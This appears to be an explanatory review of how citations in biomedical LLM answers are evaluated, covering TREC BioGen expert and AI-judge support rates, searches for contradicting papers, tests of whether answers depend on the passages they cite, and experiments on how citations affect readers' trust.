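Some tests check whole sentences against the cited source instead of first splitting them into separate claims. The result also depends on how much of the source the checker sees. A checker who sees only the abstract will reject a claim that is supported only by a table in the full paper.

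Two measures are common:

citation support rate = citations that support their sentence / all citations

citation coverage = sentences with at least one supporting citation / all sentences

Suppose an answer has four sentences. The first has two citations, one of which supports it. The second has one, which supports it. The third has two, and neither supports it. The fourth has none. Two of the five citations support their sentences, so the support rate is 40%. Two of the four sentences have a supporting citation, so the coverage is 50%. A system can raise its support rate by citing only when a match is obvious, but its coverage will fall.

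SourceCheckup (2025) tested whether cited sources supported language models' medical answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, working links did not guarantee that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model had retrieved documents.

*Towards Unified Factuality Evaluation for Biomedical QA and Summarization* (Roy and Roy, 2026) checked claims from four open models' answers to three sets of biomedical questions. The evidence contradicted 13.4% to 24.7% of the claims and neither supported nor contradicted another 23% to 41%. These rates are for claims rather than citations, so they don't show how often a cited source fails to support the claim it is attached to.

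MedRAGChecker, which checks claims against both passages and a database, has a similar limit. It compares each claim with all the retrieved passages together, so a claim can pass even if its citation points to the wrong passage.

Larger gaps in the database do more harm. Ji and colleagues first used a database that covered 63% of the pairs mentioned in the claims, such as a drug and a disease. The share of Meditron3-8B's claims that the tool marked as contradicted rose from 14.6% to 27.3%. With a database that covered 94% of the pairs, the share was 15.7%. It fell to 13.5% when the tool took the database into account only if the text check was confident that a claim was supported and the database strongly disagreed.

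For claims on which the database changed the tool's verdict, Ji and colleagues report 69.8% agreement between people and the new verdicts, and 63.4% agreement between people and the old ones. An annotator can agree with only one of two opposite verdicts, so these shares should not add up to more than 100%. Ji and colleagues must have counted agreement some other way, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

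AI judges can also disagree with each other. Ji and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o as sources of training labels and found that the two models had a kappa of only 0.13 on a set of patients' questions.

### What experts found in TREC BioGen

The largest expert check of citations comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public tests of search systems. In *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues describe a task in which systems answered 30 health questions from the public, such as which tests can confirm a urinary tract infection. None of the questions came from research biology. Each answer could contain up to 250 words and cite up to three PubMed abstracts per sentence.

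Experts fully assessed 17 sets of answers, and a language model judged the citations in the same sets. The table gives six examples and the average of all 17:

| System | Acceptable answers (experts) | Citation support rate (experts) | Citation support rate (AI judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam, Llama 8B | 100% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| Dalhousie, best fully assessed run | 100% | 85.5% | 96.7% |
| HLTCOE, run labelled GPT-5 | 100% | 70.0% | 94.5% |
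| GE HealthCare | 80% | 51.7% | 94.4% |
| Organisers' baseline | 86.7% | 45.0% | 77.8% |
| uniud, Llama 8B with BM25 | 96.7% | 29.4% | 77.2% |
| Average of all 17 | 96% | 63% | 89% |

An answer counted as acceptable if it at least partially addressed the question, so the first column is a lenient measure. The uniud system gave acceptable answers to 29 of the 30 questions, but fewer than a third of its citations supported their sentences, so readers can't infer from a sensible answer that its citations support it.

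Experts found that between 1.1% and 6.5% of the cited abstracts, depending on the system, contradicted the sentence they accompanied.

The AI judge gave all 17 systems a higher support rate than the experts did, by 6 to 48 points, but it ranked the systems in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means an identical order). In this test, the judge was therefore fairly reliable for comparing how well systems cited, although it overestimated how many citations a reader could rely on.

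Even the judge's value for ranking systems is uncertain. It comes from an evaluation toolkit that *BioACE* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) tested against experts' labels for answers to 40 earlier questions. In that test, the rankings of systems correlated poorly with the experts' rankings. The 2025 systems may have been easier to rank because their support rates differed so much.

When the judge only had to decide whether an abstract supported a sentence, its F1 was between 77 and 79 out of 100. A judge that accepted every citation could score as well, because most of the citations in the data did support their sentences. If 70% of them did, accepting every citation would give a precision of 70%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 82.

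The AI judge's leniency matters for results that no expert has checked. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.77% citation coverage and no contradicting citations for GE HealthCare's final BioGen system, but both results come from the AI judge. The same judge gave the company's earlier entry a support rate of 94.4%, compared with 51.7% from the experts.

Checking citations during writing may improve them. In *Dal@TREC25*, Arora, Jaiswal and colleagues at Dalhousie University had a second model test whether each abstract supported its sentence, and the system rewrote answers that failed. They report expert support rates of 90% with this check and 77% without it. The share of contradicting citations was 1.2% with the check and 6.2% without it. But the experts assessed only 14 questions for one version and 22 for the other, so some of the difference may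 come from the questions.

None of these studies had experts check the citations of the leading search-enabled models of late 2026. The GPT-5 entry comes closest, and experts rejected 30% of its citations. A newer model may do much better, but experts, or a judge whose leniency is known, would need to check its citations to find out.

### Finding papers that disagree

A reader who sees only supporting references may think a question is settled when it isn't. In BioGen's other task, systems therefore received single sentences from earlier answers and had to find up to three further papers supporting each sentence and up to three contradicting it.

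Experts judged the results for ten questions. Of the papers that the two best systems offered as support for a sentence, 68% supported it at least partly. The highest precision for finding contradicting papers was 8.3%, achieved by the organisers' simple baseline.

Of the papers that one Dalhousie system proposed as support for a sentence, 30% supported at least part of the sentence, but only 13% supported all of it. More than half of the papers that gave any support therefore supported only part of the sentence.

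Some of the low scores for contradiction are unavoidable. Under Gupta and colleagues' formula for recall, a system gets zero for a sentence that no paper contradicts, however good its search. One test sentence was that cannabidiol is a chemical found in cannabis, which few papers are likely to dispute.

Contradicting papers are also hard to find, partly because search methods handle negation poorly. Sahoo and colleagues tested several search methods on SciFact, a collection of claims from research papers with known supporting and contradicting abstracts. A method scores 1 if a contradicting abstract always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. A complex method based on learned similarity scored 0.023, while one built on BM25 scored 0.750.

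The BM25 system did far worse on PubMed. In the official automatic evaluation, its F1 for contradicting papers was 8.6 out of 100, although that was the second-best result of any team. The two results use different measures, but the tasks also differ, since PubMed is vastly larger than SciFact and nobody has marked which of its papers disagree. The system also kept only sentences with an explicit negation such as "no evidence of", so it would miss a paper reporting that tumours grew faster after researchers blocked protein K.

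Dalhousie's system instead wrote a second query that stated the opposite of the claim. For a sentence linking mutations in the gene RUNX2 to bone deformities and extra teeth, it searched for research showing no such link. Experts found that only 3.3% of the papers it offered as contradicting a claim actually did so.

### A supporting source that the model never used

Even a perfect support rate doesn't show whether the model used the papers it cites. A model can write from its own knowledge that haemoglobin carries oxygen, then cite one of the many papers that support the statement. Researchers call an answer faithful when it depends on the evidence it presents.

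The difference matters when a reader wants to know why the model reached a conclusion, or expects the answer to change when the evidence does, for example after a retraction. It hardly matters to a reader who only wants to confirm that haemoglobin carries oxygen.

In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, GPT-4 wrote analyses of what groups of genes do, and a separate system based on GPT-4 then added citations to make the text easier to verify. Four scientists searched the literature for every fact in 403 sentences from the analyses and fully confirmed 354 of the sentences. But GPT-4 didn't use the references when it wrote the analyses, so they can't show how it arrived at them.

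Some BioGen systems worked this way too. Dalhousie entered two that wrote the answer first and then searched for a paper to attach to every sentence, and others that searched first:

| Order of work | Questions assessed | Acceptable answers | Citation support rate (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, two systems | 20 and 26 | 100% | 54% and 61% |
| Search first, four systems | 14 to 30 | 90% to 100% | 74% to 90% |

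The answers were about equally acceptable. The answer-first systems' citations were probably weaker because those systems had to find an abstract to match a sentence they had already written, whereas a system that reads the abstracts first can write what they support. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the answer-first systems also used a different search and the experts assessed different numbers of questions.

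Searching first doesn't guarantee a faithful answer either. A model can read ten abstracts, answer from its own knowledge and cite whichever abstract fits. Sahoo and colleagues point out that ordinary RAG doesn't record which passage a statement came from. When they added one finished example to the prompt, the share of sentences with a cited source rose from half to all. This changed how the answers looked, but may not have changed how the model used the abstracts.

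*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) states that instructing GPT-4o mini to answer only from the passages prevents it from adding information from outside them, but an experiment is needed to check whether the instruction worked.

### Removing or changing the cited passage

The experiment is to change the passage and ask the question again. For the sentence about protein K, the possible results are:

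| Change to the prompt | If the model relied on the passage | If it used its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cited passage | The statement disappears or changes | The statement stays, perhaps with another citation |
| Reverse the finding, so that the tumours grow faster | The statement reverses | The statement stays, and its citation now contradicts it |
| Change a detail, such as 40% slower growth to 55% | The new number appears | The old number stays, or there is none |
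| Remove a passage that the answer did not cite | The statement stays | The statement stays |

The last row is a control. An answer can change because the prompt is shorter or because the model chooses its words partly at random, and removing an uncited passage of similar length shows how often that happens. The effect of the citation is then

dependence = share of statements that change without the cited passage − share that change without an uncited one

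If 35% of statements change in the first case and 15% in the second, the dependence is 20 points.

Removing a passage may not change the answer if another passage reports the same finding, even if the model used both. Researchers can avoid this by removing every passage that supports the statement. Reversing a finding makes the passage false, so a model may be right not to repeat it. Changing a small detail, such as an exact number, is often a better test because the model probably didn't learn the original number in training, so the new one wouldn't conflict with what it learned.

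The test of MedAgent-R1, which replaced the evidence for a question with evidence from other questions, and ClashEval, which altered values in documents, both use this principle. They measured whether final answers changed, but not whether each statement depended on the source cited beside it. Neither BioGen nor MedRAGChecker includes such a test, so their results measure support but not faithfulness.

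### Do citations raise trust even when they are wrong?

Two experiments have tested how citations affect readers. Both used the general public, and neither dealt with research biology.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people recruited online ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, depending on their group. Some citations were web pages found by searching for the text of the answer, and others were random links from earlier participants' questions.

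In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, people trusted answers more when they had citations, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. The researchers report that random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones. Nobody checked whether the relevant pages supported the answers. The system found those pages after GPT-4 had written the answers, so GPT-4 did not use any of the citations in this experiment.

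Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read AI-written search results on nine questions, mostly about public policy, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the results were. Adding reference links raised trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones.

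In Ding and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, relevant links did better than random ones. This may be because the random links came from unrelated questions, so a web address could look out of place. An invented reference on the right subject is harder to recognise and closer to what a biologist would face.

References may raise trust less for health questions. When Li and Aral analyzed the nine questions separately, references significantly raised trust for three: inflation, jobs replaced by AI, and civilian oversight of the police. They did not significantly raise trust for the two closest to medicine, one on universal healthcare and one on how often adults need vaccines. However, the sample for each question was smaller, which makes a real effect easier to miss, and the healthcare question was about policy. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a biologist would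 react to a PMID.

References raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who had not worked in technology. So scientists might be less affected, but a person's level of education is a poor indicator of how well they know a paper's subject.

Showing references raised trust, but Li and Aral found that colouring parts of the text to show the model's confidence lowered it, even when some of the colouring marked high confidence. A developer who wants users to like a tool therefore has a reason to add references and hide uncertainty, whether or not the references are sound.

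### How often readers check, and what happens then

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked citations for 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. "Checking" meant moving the mouse over the citation number to display the web address, so the share of answers for which someone opened and read a source must have been lower. Of the people who saw citations, 42% checked at least one during the session, and those who saw five per answer checked more often.

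Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. When the checked citations were random, the average rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be chance. A bad citation may therefore no longer raise trust once someone checks it. But participants chose which citations to check, and people probably check answers they already doubt. Ding and colleagues treat checking as a sign of low trust.

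Li and Aral found instead that people with more trust in the AI results clicked on them more often but spent less time on them. People may click out of interest rather than doubt, so the number of clicks on references is a poor measure of verification. Participants spent more time on results with references than on those without, but it is unclear whether they used that time to compare the answer with its sources.

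A reader who checks one citation learns little about the others. If 63% of citations support their sentences, as in the average BioGen system, an answer with ten citations has about four that don't. A reader who checks one at random has a 37% chance of finding an unsupported sentence, and would need to check about five to have a 90% chance of finding at least one.

### Clinicians and biologists

There is less evidence on professionals. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* reports interviews with physicians in the United States and the Netherlands, who described checking answers against their own knowledge, rereading them, asking the model further questions and looking at its references. One Dutch physician used the search tool Perplexity because it lists its sources.

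Checking the references made the physicians feel secure. The interviews can't show whether that feeling was justified, because nobody compared the answers with their sources. The physicians also said they considered how reliable a source was and what methods it used. That is a sensible check on quality, but even a respected guideline may not support the sentence that cites it.

The closest evidence for biologists is the review of GPT-4's gene analyses, in which four scientists could not fully verify 49 of the 403 sentences. In 15 of these, GPT-4 had assigned a gene the wrong function. For example, it linked WDTC1 to cell division and cell death, whereas the literature describes a protein that marks other proteins with a tag called ubiquitin and affects fat formation. The other 34 sentences were speculation. Close reading can catch such problems, but these scientists had the task of finding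 evidence for every fact, which a biologist with a quick question is unlikely to do.

None of these studies tested whether citations help people catch errors. Researchers could test this by giving biologists answers with planted mistakes, such as a result from cultured cells reported as a result in mice, and showing citations to only half of the biologists. They would count the mistakes found and the correct statements wrongly rejected, and measure the time spent. Citations could increase or decrease the number of mistakes found, because they let readers check a claim but may also make them less inclined to do so.
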